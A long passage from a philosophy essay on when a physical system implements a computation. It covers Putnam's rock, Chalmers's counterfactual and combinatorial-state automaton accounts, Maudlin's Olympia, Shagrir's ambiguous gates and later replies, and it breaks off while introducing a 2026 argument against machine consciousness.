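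Another reply is that the interpreter can be removed gradually by breaking a computation into simpler steps. A computer may multiply six by eight by repeated addition, which it does by converting the numbers to binary and performing steps as simple as printing a zero or erasing a one. Daniel Dennett had argued that this eliminates the homunculus, an imaginary agent inside the system who understands its symbols, because the simplest steps require no intelligence. Searle objects that someone still has to treat a physical event as printing a zero. The user does this for an ordinary computer, but a brain has no user. This objection succeeds only if Searle is already right that symbols require an interpreter.

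Searle also argued that programs have no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. He accepts that we can explain what happens when someone presses a key by saying that the machine is running the text editor vi and not emacs, but he thinks such explanations work because we know that a person programmed the machine. In nature, with no programmer, we would have only the pattern. He points out that a word processor simulates a typewriter, but nobody concludes that typewriters work by implementing word-processing programs. He makes an exception for a person who does long division by consciously following the rules, because the rules then help to cause what the person does.

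Searle grants that anyone who knows that a pattern exists in a system can predict the pattern's later stages from its earlier ones. Putnam's map can't be used this way, because to decide whether the rock's state at 12:06 belongs to a or b, we must already know that the rock will be in that state at 12:06. A pattern that supports predictions is therefore much harder to find than a pattern of Putnam's kind, even if Searle is right that neither is intrinsically a computation.

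Searle's comparison with carburettors also bears on definitions of optimization. He puts thermostats in the same category, because both devices have to produce certain physical effects. If a thermostat's target is a room at 20 degrees, we can check whether the room has reached it without assigning symbols to the air. An observer may still choose which outcome to call the target, as Taylor complained in 1950, but that differs in kind from deciding what counts as a 0. Searle's argument about syntax would apply to a target such as a won game of chess, because an arrangement of pieces counts as a win only under rules that people have agreed on.

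## Counterfactuals and combinatorial-state automata, 1989 to 2002

Putnam's map for the light switch covered only the presses that occurred, and Chalmers based his reply on this omission. He set out the main idea in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which he wrote in 1993, and first published it in *On implementing a computation* (1994). He proposed that a physical system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. In his 1996 paper, he applies this idea to Putnam's proof, finds two faults, repairs both, and argues that even the repaired proof does not threaten computational theories of mind.

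### What the rock would have done

The simple mapping account requires a system's transitions to match the automaton's only during the period in question. Chalmers also requires that the system would go into the right next state however it came to be in its current one, perhaps with an exception for extraordinary circumstances. He calls this a strong conditional and compares it to the law of gravity, which would not be a law if the force appeared only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions.

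Putnam's rock fails this requirement even for the transitions it went through. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock would still have spent the first minute in state a, but it might then have entered states that are not in b or in any other set on Putnam's list. Chalmers objects to the omniscient being's use of later boundary conditions because they include everything that will reach the rock in the next minute. The prediction therefore already accounts for any disturbance, and we learn little from its success about the connection between a and b.

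The rock also has nothing that corresponds to states the automaton never entered. Suppose an automaton's rule includes A → B, B → A, C → D and D → E. If it starts in A, it alternates between A and B forever, and Putnam's method assigns no physical states to C, D or E. If we used C to label states the rock never entered, the statement "whenever the rock was in C, it went into D" would be true only because the rock was never in C. Chalmers, who credits the observation to Joseph O'Rourke, says that Putnam reproduced a trace of the automaton, the sequence of states on one run. Many different automata can have the same trace.

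He therefore revises the definition. A physical system implements an inputless FSA during a period if there is a map f from its physical states onto all the formal states such that, for every transition P → Q in the automaton's rule, being in a state p with f(p) = P causes the system to enter a state q with f(q) = Q.

Putnam's complaint about similarity between possible worlds does not apply to strong conditionals, because they cover all, or nearly all, of the situations in which the system is in state a, regardless of how closely those situations resemble the actual one. Sommerhoff's test for purposive behaviour had a similar form, requiring that a response would still match its surroundings across a range of circumstances.

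### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that adding two parts, a clock and a dial, is enough to remove these faults. A clock is a subsystem that reliably passes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. A dial is a subsystem that has as many states as we like and stays in whichever one someone sets. He thinks most physical systems contain both. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock, and marks on a rock as the dial.

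His claim is that every system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless FSA, strong conditionals included. Take the three-state automaton from the previous section, whose rule is A → B, B → C and C → B, but start it in B. It then alternates between B and C and never visits A. Suppose the dial is at 1 during the actual run. We label the clock's states with that run, then use a second dial setting for a run that starts in A:

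| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 | Clock 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | B | C | B | C | B |
| Dial at 2 | A | B | C | B | C |

The state map assigns A to "dial 2 and clock 1", and B and C to every combination that carries those labels. A cloud can't disrupt these transitions, because the clock is reliable. The unvisited state A now has a physical counterpart too. If the dial had been at 2 when the clock was at 1, the system would have moved to "dial 2 and clock 2", which carries the label B. An automaton with more unvisited states may need more dial settings. The last clock reading poses a minor problem because nothing follows it, so Chalmers assumes a clock with infinitely many states. He thinks most continuous systems probably contain one.

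This restores nearly all of Putnam's first result, but Chalmers thinks it reveals a weakness in inputless FSAs, not in the computational theory of mind. The states of such an automaton form one or more unbranching lines, which may merge and always end in cycles. Anything that moves reliably along a line can match that structure (which also makes clocks awkward for definitions of optimization, since anyone can name a late reading as the target). People differ from these automata because they would have acted differently in other circumstances. Chalmers says a videotape of someone's life might go through the same sequence of states as the person but would not be a cognitive system.

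### How a device that outputs zero can test for primes

Inputs allow branching, because the next state depends on the input as well as the current state. For an FSA with inputs and outputs, each rule has the form (I, S) → (S′, O), meaning that input I in state S leads to state S′ and output O. A system that implements the FSA must satisfy a strong conditional for every pair of input and state, including pairs that never occurred.

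A clock and a dial no longer suffice. Suppose we describe the light switch by its contacts and a built-in clock, and try to map its states to those of the automaton that counts presses in fours. After two minutes, the contacts are open whether someone has pressed the button twice or not at all. The clock also reads the same in both cases, so the switch is in the same physical state. But the counter should be in state 2 after two presses and state 0 after none, and a state map can't assign both to one physical state.

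Chalmers gets around this too, by supposing that the system has an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. For the switch, this could be a strip of paper that gets a mark for each press and a blank for each minute without one. Two presses and two untouched minutes now leave different strips. We map each strip to the state that the counter would reach after the inputs recorded on it. Each strip then corresponds to exactly one counter state, and whatever input comes next, the longer strip corresponds to the right state too. If some states of an automaton can't be reached from its starting state, we use a dial as before. Any system with an input memory and a dial therefore implements every FSA that has the same input-output dependencies.

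One could reply that the strip really does keep count of the presses, but that reply is much less plausible for the prime tester that always outputs zero. Suppose the tester tries one divisor per step and someone enters 91. After six more steps, it has tried every number from 2 to 7 and found that 7 divides 91. A device that only outputs zero can match this if it keeps a list of its inputs. The map assigns the list "91, followed by six blanks" to the formal state in which the tester has found the divisor 7. The number 7 isn't on the list, and the division was done by whoever drew up the map, not by the device. Even so, the device satisfies every strong conditional, because any number entered would have produced a list that the map assigns to the correct formal state.

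Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but accepts it for FSAs. The result leaves functionalism close to behaviourism, which Putnam said functionalism implied. Two people who behave alike would have to be mentally alike, provided each carried a video camera to record inputs and a dial in a pocket. A giant lookup table listing a reply to every possible history of inputs may also implement every FSA with the right behaviour, though this is uncertain because any real table is finite and eventually runs out.

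He adds another argument that Putnam had not used. According to a standard theorem, any two FSAs with the same input-output dependencies implement a common, simpler FSA. The light switch and the four-counter, for instance, both implement a two-state machine that registers whether the number of presses is odd or even (the four-counter does so when 0 is grouped with 2 and 1 with 3). If a system's mental properties come from the simplest automaton that suffices for its behaviour, and any extra structure is a detail of implementation, then systems with the same behaviour must have the same mental properties. To avoid this conclusion, a functionalist has to reject that principle or stop using FSAs to describe minds.

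### States with separate parts

Chalmers replaces FSAs because their states are single labels with no internal structure, whereas a brain has billions of interacting parts. He defines the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), whose state is a list [S¹, S², ..., Sⁿ]. Each component can take a finite number of values, called substates, much as a square on a Turing machine's tape can hold one of several symbols. Each component also has its own rule for determining its next substate. The rule can depend on the whole previous list and the inputs, but often depends on only a few neighbouring components. Inputs and outputs can also be lists.

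A physical system implements a CSA if it meets these conditions:

1. We can divide the system's internal state into substates [s¹, s², ..., sⁿ], with a distinct physical region for each component.
2. There is a map from the substates of each region to the substates of the corresponding component, together with similar maps for inputs and outputs.
3. For every formal transition ([I¹, ..., Iᵏ], [S¹, ..., Sⁿ]) → ([S′¹, ..., S′ⁿ], [O¹, ..., Oˡ]), if the system's substates and inputs map to those on the left, this causes it to enter substates and produce outputs that map to those on the right.

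A finite CSA can't compute anything that an FSA can't, since we can always treat each complete list of component values as a single state. But a CSA is much harder to implement. We can see why by rewriting the four-counter with two components, L and H, each 0 or 1, so that the count is 2H + L. A press always changes L, but it changes H only if L was 1 before the press. Without a press, neither changes.

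The switch and its paper strip cannot implement this version. The contacts can stand for L, since every press changes them, so the strip has to stand for H. If the strip starts blank, a press must leave H unchanged when the contacts are in their L = 0 position and change H when they are in their L = 1 position. The strip ends up with one mark in both cases, so a strip with one mark would need two different values of H. No map can assign it both, because a press has the same effect on the strip whatever the position of the contacts, whereas its effect on H depends on L.

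On an ordinary run, a blank strip never occurs together with contacts in the L = 1 position. But someone could produce that combination by moving the contacts by hand, and strong conditionals cover a state however it came about. Because the parts can vary independently, we can't label only the combinations that occur. Every region must also respond correctly when its state is combined with any state of the others. Two relays with suitable wiring between them would pass, because the first would affect what the second does.

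The requirement of distinct regions is essential because without it the strip can stand for both components. L is 1 when the strip has an odd number of marks, and H is 1 when dividing the number of marks by four leaves a remainder of 2 or 3. Each added mark then changes both values correctly, and no mixed combinations can arise. Chalmers proves this in general. If a system implements the FSA we get by treating each complete list as one state, we can represent each value of each component by the disjunction of all the physical states that map to a list with that value in that position. These disjunctions satisfy all the transition rules of the CSA, so the CSA's added structure doesn't exclude any system that implements the FSA.

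But requiring a distinct region for each component excludes some ordinary computers. With virtual memory, a computer can store the same variable in different places at different times and use a pointer to find it. Chalmers suggests that looser independence might be enough. He also suggests a two-stage definition in which the computer implements a more complicated CSA that includes the pointers, and this CSA has the right mathematical relation to the original one. He leaves open how loose the condition can be without readmitting false implementations, and later critics attacked the CSA on this point among others.

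### A counterexample larger than the universe

False implementations of a CSA remain possible in principle. The strip failed because it didn't register what the contacts were doing. We could avoid that failure by making every part record the full state of every other part. Chalmers describes a system with three components containing the strings a, b and c. On receiving input I, it changes from [a, b, c] to [abcI, abcI, abcI]. Each new string contains the complete previous state and the input, so no two different situations produce the same string. We can then label the new strings however the CSA requires, even for combinations that mix the parts.

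Each string at least triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is at least 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times as long. If each string began as a single atom, the system would need more atoms than the observable universe contains (roughly 10⁸⁰) within about 170 steps. Chalmers argues that every false implementation of this kind must grow in a similar way. If a system has n components with k possible values each, every component must be able to register kⁿ combinations after one step, and k to the power n² after two. The space needed to store kᵐ possibilities is proportional to m, so the system grows by a factor of n at each step. A system with as many components as a brain would reach the size of the universe in the number of steps a brain takes in a fraction of a second.

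This protects the claim that rocks don't implement complex CSAs, but Chalmers was not satisfied. He thinks that the expanding system lacks the right causal structure and that a good definition should exclude it on those grounds, whatever its size. He proposes two possible additions without working out either of them:

- **A uniformity clause** would require a single causal mechanism behind each formal transition. In the expanding system, an enormous number of unrelated physical changes count as the same transition.
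- **A causal relevance clause** would require the states that we map to make a difference to how the system works. Nothing in the zero-outputting device reads its list of inputs, so the list would not qualify. The trouble is that a genuine prime tester always outputs zero too, so its calculations make no difference to its output either.

The uniformity clause fits badly with his refusal to exclude Putnam's disjunctive states as unnatural, because the clause needs a similar distinction between mechanisms, which is not obviously easier to draw.

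### Copeland's honest models

Jack Copeland proved a version of Searle's claim about the wall in 1996, but he also wanted to block its conclusion. *Do Walls Compute After All?* (Scheutz 1998) sets out Copeland's account. A labelling scheme picks out parts of an object and gives a method for telling which label each part has at any time. The object computes a function if, under some labelling scheme, a formal description of a machine and its algorithm is true of it.

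Copeland imagines making the description true of a wall by recording the contents of a real computer's registers at each step as it runs WordStar, then labelling parts of the wall to match the record. He objects that the computing happened outside the wall, that the labels apply only to the period the record covers, and that they don't support claims about what the machine would have done in other circumstances. He therefore counts only "honest" models, which must meet at least two conditions. Nobody may construct the labelling scheme after the fact, and the interpretation must make the appropriate counterfactuals true. He thinks either condition alone excludes the wall.

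Copeland's condition about counterfactuals is much like Chalmers's requirement of strong conditionals. His ban on labels chosen after the fact resembles a ban on post-hoc targets in definitions of optimization. That ban is less secure, because it concerns when the labels were written rather than what the object is like. In *Dancing with Pixies*, Bishop considers Douglas Hofstadter's similar objection that a map of this kind is "not science" because we can draw it up only after the program has run. Bishop replies that we can repeat the run with the same input, and by then we know which states to expect. The table for the clock and dial does not even need a first run, because anyone who knows the automaton's rule can fill it in before the clock starts. The right counterfactuals also hold under this table, so it meets both of Copeland's conditions.

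Copeland proposed the two conditions as necessary, and Scheutz argues that they are not sufficient. Scheutz also doubts that a theory of implementation should depend on counterfactuals, because it would then be subject to every dispute about what makes counterfactuals true. Even a successful counterfactual test would not limit computation to computers. Campbell and Yang write in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* that philosophers usually take the counterfactual account to imply limited pancomputationalism for deterministic systems. Chalmers's version of that thesis is that every system implements a CSA with one state and most implement one with two.

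### Machinery that never moves

Strong conditionals concern events that may never occur, and it can seem strange that such events should affect what a system is doing now. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had turned this into an argument in 1989, a year after Putnam's book appeared. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that the following claims can't all be true:

1. Any machine that runs a certain program on certain data has a particular conscious experience while it does so.
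2. Nothing has that experience unless it is performing a nontrivial computation.
3. What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period, so an inert object that never interacts with the system makes no difference.

He asks "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" and builds one as follows:

1. Begin with a machine called Klara that runs the program. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty.
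2. Rearrange the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them on this run. If Klara returns to a trough, put a second trough at the later place and join the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same value.
3. Replace Klara with an arm that travels once along the row, filling and emptying the troughs exactly as Klara would have done.
4. Fit each trough with a float, and chain the float to a copy of Klara that a block of wood holds still in the state that Klara would have reached at that step. If a trough doesn't have the expected contents, its float moves and pulls out the block. That copy then takes over, and the arm stops.

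Maudlin calls the complete machine Olympia. Olympia does what the program requires whatever data the troughs contain, so it satisfies all the program's conditionals. When the troughs contain the expected data, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays motionless, with gears that may not even touch. The first claim implies that Olympia then has the experience. The third implies that the arm would have it even if we disconnected the copies, since the activity would be the same. But the arm alone would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so it performs no nontrivial computation, and the second claim implies that it has no experience.

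Maudlin rejects a computational theory of consciousness, but his argument doesn't support Putnam. He agrees that a machine runs a program only if it would have responded correctly to other data, and he says the arm alone is not running one. He also rules out arbitrary states, such as a rock's "sitting on the table from 12:00 to 12:01".

A defender of such a theory could say that Olympia's activity does differ from the arm's, because different counterfactuals are true of it. Maudlin thinks that this makes the third claim empty. If any difference can count as a difference in physical activity, someone who believes in immaterial souls can accept the claim too. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, replies that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. Chalmers mentions Maudlin only in a note, which says that the counterfactuals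 are part of what makes something a computational organization and that the argument needs a separate, detailed treatment. If Chalmers is right about the counterfactuals, a defender of a computational theory of consciousness has to give up Maudlin's third claim and accept that connecting or disconnecting motionless machinery could change what someone feels.

### Bishop's robots

Mark Bishop, a cybernetics researcher at the University of Reading, used untriggered conditionals to revive Putnam's argument. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) begins with Turing's example of a wheel that clicks through three positions, one each second, unless someone applies a brake. From any position, the wheel can move on or stay. But if we already know that the brake will be off for the next seven seconds, each starting position leads to only one possible sequence. Fixing the input turns a branching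 machine into an unbranching one, which Putnam's method can match.

Bishop therefore defends a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a finite period, any open system reproduces the trace of a given program running on a known input. Chalmers could accept this, since he agrees that Putnam's construction captures a trace. They disagree about whether a trace is enough for experience.

Bishop imagines a robot, R1, which has experiences because of its program and spends some time looking at a red square. He then deletes, one at a time, the branches of the program that the robot did not take. Deleting them all leaves R2, which goes through the same states in a fixed order. If R2 has no experience of red, the experience must have faded or vanished during the deletions. But each deletion removed only instructions that the robot never used. Bishop thinks that saying their removal changed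 what the robot felt would be a form of dualism, so he concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience, and that any open system has it too.

Bishop adapted this argument from one of Chalmers's own. He reports that Chalmers rejected the adaptation in discussion because R2, unlike R1, is not sensitive to its input and "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop answers that losing sensitivity can't matter by itself. Suppose a fault leaves R1's frame store, the memory that holds its camera image, permanently showing a red square. The robot would now report red whatever was in front of it. Its program and the numbers it reads would be the same as before, so its experience should be the same too.

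This answer is weaker than the deletion argument. With a faulty frame store, R1 is no longer sensitive to the world, but its program would still respond differently if the numbers in the store changed. R2 has lost that internal sensitivity as well. Chalmers had discussed a case similar to R1's in 1996. He said that a blind, deaf and paralysed person still implements an automaton with inputs, provided that we count stimulation of the optic nerve or visual cortex as the input.

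Bishop's step from R2 to any open system is also doubtful. The deletions are persuasive because the robot's physical activity stays the same, whereas replacing the robot with a rock changes nearly all of it. Bishop relies here on the computationalist view that hardware doesn't matter. But Chalmers holds this view only for systems with the same causal organization, which for him includes the conditionals.

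Bishop separates computation from experience in his reply to an objection from Peter Fletcher, a lecturer in computing at Keele University. Fletcher pointed out that going through a certain sequence of states isn't enough for a system to recognize a string of symbols, because recognition also depends on what the system would have done with other strings. Bishop allows that this may be true of recognition but denies that it is true of experience. Many ordinary descriptions also depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, a working smoke alarm protects a house even if it has never sounded, whereas a plastic replica doesn't. Strong conditionals can therefore be part of implementing an automaton even if nothing ever triggers them. Maudlin and Bishop challenge the further claim of computational sufficiency, because it is much harder to believe that whether someone is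 in pain now could depend on machinery that never moves.

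## What the structural reply left open, 1998 to 2026

Maudlin and Bishop doubted that conditionals that are never triggered could matter to experience. Other critics accepted the conditionals but questioned whether definitions built on them, such as Chalmers's definition for CSAs, which requires separate physical regions, exclude false implementations. Some looked for trivial systems that still satisfy such definitions. Others pointed out that an ordinary circuit can meet every requirement and carry out two computations at once.

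### A wall that takes input

The earliest of these constructions was aimed at Copeland, who had required that nobody draw up a labelling after the fact and that the labelling support the right counterfactuals. Scheutz extended Putnam's method to automata with inputs by treating an object's surface as the place where input arrives and its interior as the place where the automaton's states occur. For a wall and a given string of input characters, the construction goes as follows:

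1. Divide a finite period into an endless series of shorter and shorter intervals, so that a string of any length will fit.
2. Label the interior during the first interval with the automaton's start state.
3. Label the surface during each interval with the next character in the string.
4. Look up the state that the automaton enters on reading that character, and give this label to the interior during the next interval.

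Scheutz argues that this labelling is not after the fact, because the same recipe works for every possible string and can be stated in advance. He thinks the wall satisfies the counterfactual requirement vacuously, since each labelling covers only one string. He adds that real computers don't support every counterfactual either, because a PC in a strong magnetic field stops working correctly.

Step 3 is the weak point, because the string has no effect on the wall. The same surface during the second interval stands for a press if the string is "press, press" and for no press if the string is "press, no press". Chalmers requires a state map to give each physical state a single label, so the construction doesn't threaten his definition, but it does show that Copeland's two conditions need tighter wording. Scheutz concluded only that nobody yet had an adequate theory of implementation, not that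 Searle was right about walls.

### Components that never interact

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations very like the ones CSAs were meant to exclude. To see how this might work, take the two-component counter from the previous section, in which the count is 2H + L, and suppose that it adds one every minute without waiting for a press. Let one box stand for L and another for H, each containing a clock and a dial with four settings, one for each possible starting count. We set both dials to the same starting count. For any later minute, we work out what the count should be and label the boxes with the matching values of L and H. The labels follow the counter's rule from every starting count, but neither box ever affects the other.

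Chalmers can exclude these boxes if the dials can be turned separately. Suppose the L box's dial is at 0 and the H box's dial is at 3. After one minute the labels are L = 1 and H = 0, which is a count of 1, so a minute later they should be L = 0 and H = 1, but both are 0. If a rod joins the dials so that they only turn together, however, these settings can't arise unless someone breaks the rod, and Chalmers was willing to make exceptions for extraordinary circumstances. Whether the boxes implement the counter then depends on how much tampering the conditionals have to cover.

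Brown also thinks that CSAs are too powerful to be a model of computation in the usual sense. Each component's rule may depend on the whole previous list, so a CSA can perform any computation in a single step. For example, one component could go to 1 whenever the others encode a prime number. Unless we add restrictions that Chalmers did not specify, CSAs can even "compute" the uncomputable. If the list is infinitely long, a component could go to 1 exactly when the others describe a program that eventually halts, which Turing proved no program can determine in every case. We could probably prevent this by making each component depend on only a few neighbours and giving nearly all of them the same rule, as with the squares of a Turing machine's tape. But then the CSA would look more like one particular kind of computer than a format for describing all of them.

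### What counts as a separate part

Chalmers's account therefore depends heavily on what makes components independent. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, calls independence the account's most important element, because without it a combinatorial-state automaton is just a finite-state automaton in a different notation. The first can be translated into the second by numbering the possible values of each component 1, 2, 3 and so on, then using these values as exponents of successive primes. The list [2, 1] becomes 2² × 3¹ = 12, and [1, 2] becomes 2¹ × 3² = 18. No two lists share a number, so an automaton whose states are these numbers has exactly the same transitions but no components.

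Only a requirement on the physical system can distinguish the two, and Sprevak argues that distinct spatial regions are the wrong requirement. Radio signals at different frequencies can carry separate information through the same space. Mercury delay lines, an early form of computer memory, held pulses that travelled through the same tube and differed only in timing. A machine that stored its components in either way could compute without giving each one its own region. Chalmers had already noticed a similar problem with pointers.

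Sprevak also argues that distinct regions are not sufficient. He picks several neighbouring regions of an arbitrary object, applies Putnam's construction to each, and treats their shared borders as inputs and outputs that we may label as we like. The regions then seem to pass information to one another as the CSA requires. He says it is not hard to give these transitions the necessary counterfactual force, but he doesn't show how, and the light switch and its paper strip failed on this point. His case that distinct regions are insufficient is therefore much weaker than his case that they are unnecessary.

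Chalmers applies his definition to other kinds of computer by redescribing them as CSAs. For a Turing machine, this means putting the state of the head and the contents of every square into one long list. Sprevak also objects that such a translation can preserve what a machine computes but lose how it computes it. First, a Turing machine keeps its data on the tape and its control in the head, whereas the list treats both alike. Second, a Turing machine whose head is on square 1 must pass over every square in between to read square 15,000, whereas a CSA component can depend on any other component immediately.

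We could mark some components as data and others as control, and add rules that force the CSA to work through the squares in order. But each addition that makes CSAs fit Turing machines better makes them fit other architectures worse. One of Sprevak's examples is MOSAIC, a model of the brain's control of movement that has continuous quantities and no common clock. If he is right, Chalmers has given implementation conditions for CSAs but not for many of the models that cognitive scientists use.

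Sprevak's remaining complaint is that nobody has explained what the mapping relation is. If it holds between physical states and abstract mathematical objects, a theory of implementation seems to require that such objects exist. The question is fair, but it also comes up whenever a physicist assigns a number to a temperature, so it gives us little reason to doubt computation in particular.

### One circuit, two computations

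Shagrir accepts that very few systems implement a complex CSA, but he argues that one system could implement several of them. His examples are electronic gates that respond to three ranges of voltage. Call 0 to 2.5 volts low, 2.5 to 5 volts middle, and 5 to 10 volts high. Two of his gates behave like this:

| The two input voltages | Gate P emits | Gate S emits |
|---|---|---|
| both high | high | high |
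| both low | low | low |
| one low, the other middle or high | middle | low |
| any other pair | middle | middle |

If only high voltages count as 1, both gates compute AND. If middle voltages also count as 1, S still computes AND, but P computes OR. A series of gates in the order S, P, S, P therefore performs four AND operations on the first reading and alternates between AND and OR on the second. Within each reading, the cut-off is the same for every gate.

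When both inputs to gate S are at 3 volts, S computes 0 AND 0 = 0 on one reading and 1 AND 1 = 1 on the other. A larger machine made of such gates could implement the same automaton twice, with the two copies in different states at the same moment.

This construction uses none of the tricks that made Putnam's argument about the rock suspect. The labels group neighbouring voltages, the gates would respond correctly even to inputs they never receive, and each gate is a separate part. Shagrir argues that engineers could in principle build very complex automata this way. If implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind, they could then build one device with two minds, and one might see a red ball where the other saw a blue one.

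Chalmers had already accepted in 1996 that one piece of matter might have more than one mind, giving the example of a powerful computer that runs two complex AI programs at once. But such a computer does separate work for each program, whereas Shagrir's device carries out a single electrical process that we can read in two ways. Shagrir thinks that the extra minds would be deluded and have no effects of their own, and that this makes computational sufficiency less plausible.

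Shagrir's result is much more limited than Putnam's, since three voltage ranges allow only two cut-offs and the gates do not implement every computation. But it still threatens the claim that there is one fact about what a system computes. A defender of that claim could say that the mind belongs to the most detailed automaton, which here has three values rather than two. Shagrir considers this ad hoc, because a person would then stop having a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two.

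### Restrictions on groupings, inputs and outputs

Chalmers declined to reject Putnam's disjunctive states for being unnatural, but others were more willing to. Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 that the components of a computation should correspond to independent parts of the physical system, and that the detailed states grouped together should be physically similar. This rules out Putnam's state a. Shagrir agrees with the proposal but points out that his own gates satisfy it.

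The restriction could also exclude too much. Sprevak notes that the states of an ordinary PC are often disjunctions of electrical signals in different components at different locations. We need a standard of similarity that allows these groupings but rejects Putnam's. If whether something has a mind is to be an objective matter, that standard can't simply be that the PC's groupings are useful to us.

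Scheutz later tried to supply such a standard. According to Shagrir, Scheutz proposed in 2001 that a system implements an automaton only relative to a fixed physical theory, such as circuit theory, which already determines which states are grouped together. Under that theory, the system has a characteristic automaton that captures its whole causal structure at that level, and it implements only automata no more complex than this one. A rock's characteristic automaton might be very simple under a theory of large objects, even if quantum mechanics would provide enough states for a far more complex one. What a system implements therefore depends greatly on the level chosen. In 1990 Christopher Moore showed that even the motion of a single particle bouncing between mirrors can contain a universal Turing machine, with the tape and the table of instructions encoded in the binary digits of the particle's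 position.

A computer engineer has a good reason to choose circuit theory, because she knows what the machine is for. Shagrir objects that someone who uses computation to explain minds doesn't have this reason. If we choose a detailed level of description for humans and a crude one for rocks because humans have minds, we assume what we set out to explain.

Restricting inputs and outputs causes similar problems. If a computation must end in a particular kind of physical movement, a robot with metal arms can't compute the same thing as a person with flesh arms, and computation then depends on what a system is made of. If we describe the outputs more abstractly, as "movement" and "no movement", Shagrir can build his ambiguity into them as well. He imagines an arm that moves slightly when it receives a middle voltage and more when it receives a high one. We can count the slight movement as movement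 or not, just as we could count 3 volts as 1 or 0.

### Meaning, function and a possible circle

On a semantic account, what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. This could settle the question about gate P. Suppose P is part of a fire alarm and any voltage above 2.5 represents smoke at one of two detectors. P then computes OR, even if its voltages could be interpreted differently. Shagrir has defended such an account in other work, and Sprevak suggests that representation could also explain what makes two components independent.

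Neuroscientists do often describe the brain this way. One circuit that controls eye movements turns signals that encode the eyes' velocity into signals that encode their position, so scientists say it computes an integral. The philosopher Michael Rescorla points out that researchers study rats' mental maps by asking what the maps represent and which neurons implement them, without describing any formal symbols in between. Schweizer, who prefers the simple mapping account, replies that this leaves out the computation. He sees no clear sense in which the circuit carries out one procedure rather than another until someone specifies the steps from velocity to position.

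Chalmers leaves representation out of his definition because he thinks that it is poorly understood and that computations are specified by their syntax. Including it would also create a problem for the many cognitive scientists who hope to explain how a brain represents anything by describing what it computes. If a system computes only because its states represent something, they need another explanation of representation, perhaps in terms of what causes the states or what the organism does with them.

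Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account uses function instead of meaning. On this view, a physical system computes only if it is a mechanism that has the function of processing its inputs according to a rule. Rocks and hurricanes don't compute because they don't have functions. The account also explains mistakes, since a calculator with a faulty circuit has done something wrong only if there was something it was supposed to do. Piccinini holds that we identify a mechanism's function partly from how it interacts with its surroundings. The relevant surroundings might include only a keyboard and a screen, or sensory receptors and muscle fibres.

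Shagrir thinks this proposal has merits but can't rescue computational sufficiency. If gate P implements both AND and OR, and its connections determine which one matters, then having a mind depends on the connections as well as the automaton. If we count the connections as part of the automaton, we have to describe them too, and we face the earlier choice between a particular kind of physical movement and an abstract description that can be read in two ways. Piccinini can accept this, because he wasn't trying to defend computational sufficiency.

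A more serious difficulty arises if we also use computation to define goals. Suppose we say that a thermostat computes the difference between the room's temperature and 20 degrees because its function is to keep the room at 20. If we then say that its goal is 20 degrees because it computes this difference, our reasoning is circular, since we already used that goal to identify the computation. An observer who had assigned it the function of keeping the room at 15 degrees could argue for that goal in the same way.

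To break the circle, we need an account of function that doesn't mention computation. We can define a thermostat's function by its designer's intentions, and a kidney's by what natural selection favoured. Both accounts make function depend on history, so an exact copy of a brain that formed by accident would have no functions and compute nothing, even though it would behave just like the original. Bedau's suggestion that a system's goals depend on what is good for it would also break the circle, but only if we can say what is good for the system without first knowing its goals.

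### Living with trivial computation

Schweizer, who rejects computational sufficiency, avoids these difficulties. He can accept that the bucket of water implements every program and still ask which computational descriptions are worth using. He brings back many of the restrictions above, but as requirements on a good explanation in a particular science. A model of a Coke machine, for instance, should take real coins as inputs and real cans as outputs, and its internal states should correspond to the steps by which a coin releases a can.

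In the same way, a computational model of the brain should make two kinds of prediction. If cognitive scientists think the brain manipulates sentences in an internal language, their model should predict how a person will answer a new question. It should also predict the next neural state, because each step of the formal procedure corresponds to a state of the brain. A map from the same procedure to a bucket of water makes neither kind of prediction. Schweizer compares this approach to Dennett's view that we may treat something as having beliefs whenever doing so helps us predict its behavior. Computational descriptions can be more or less successful, so he regards implementation as a matter of degree.

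Schweizer and Chalmers would probably reject most of the same maps, but they disagree about whether a rejected map is false or merely useless. The difference matters little to a cognitive scientist who wants to predict behaviour. It matters much more to someone who wants to know whether a machine is conscious, because a map's usefulness to an observer doesn't seem to be the kind of fact that could determine whether the machine feels anything.

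Usefulness can be partly objective, however. In 2019 Tyler Millhouse proposed comparing computational interpretations by algorithmic simplicity, measured roughly by the length of the shortest program that would produce them. Putnam's map for a rock does badly because it needs a new entry for every interval, whereas a map for a light switch needs only two entries however long the switch is in use. Schweizer agrees that this ranks maps objectively but doesn't think a high rank makes a computation real.

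Some less sweeping views also accept that one system has many computational descriptions. On Curtis-Trudel's view, for instance, P computes AND in a context where only high voltages count as 1. Jonny Lee argued in 2018 for a pluralism that accepts both mechanistic and semantic accounts. Such views deal easily with Shagrir's gates because they don't require a single right answer about what the gates compute. They are harder to combine with computational sufficiency, because whether a circuit is in pain can't depend on how we label its voltages, even though two engineers can label them differently without disagreeing.

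### The mapmaker argument

Searle's claim that computation exists only relative to an observer returned in March 2026 as an argument against machine consciousness. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation can't be enough for consciousness because of the way physics relates to information. Alexander Lerchner is a researcher at Google DeepMind, but he states that his findings do not reflect his employer's views, as PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports. His argument can be put in four steps:

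1. Physical processes are continuous, whereas symbolic computation requires a finite set of distinct states.
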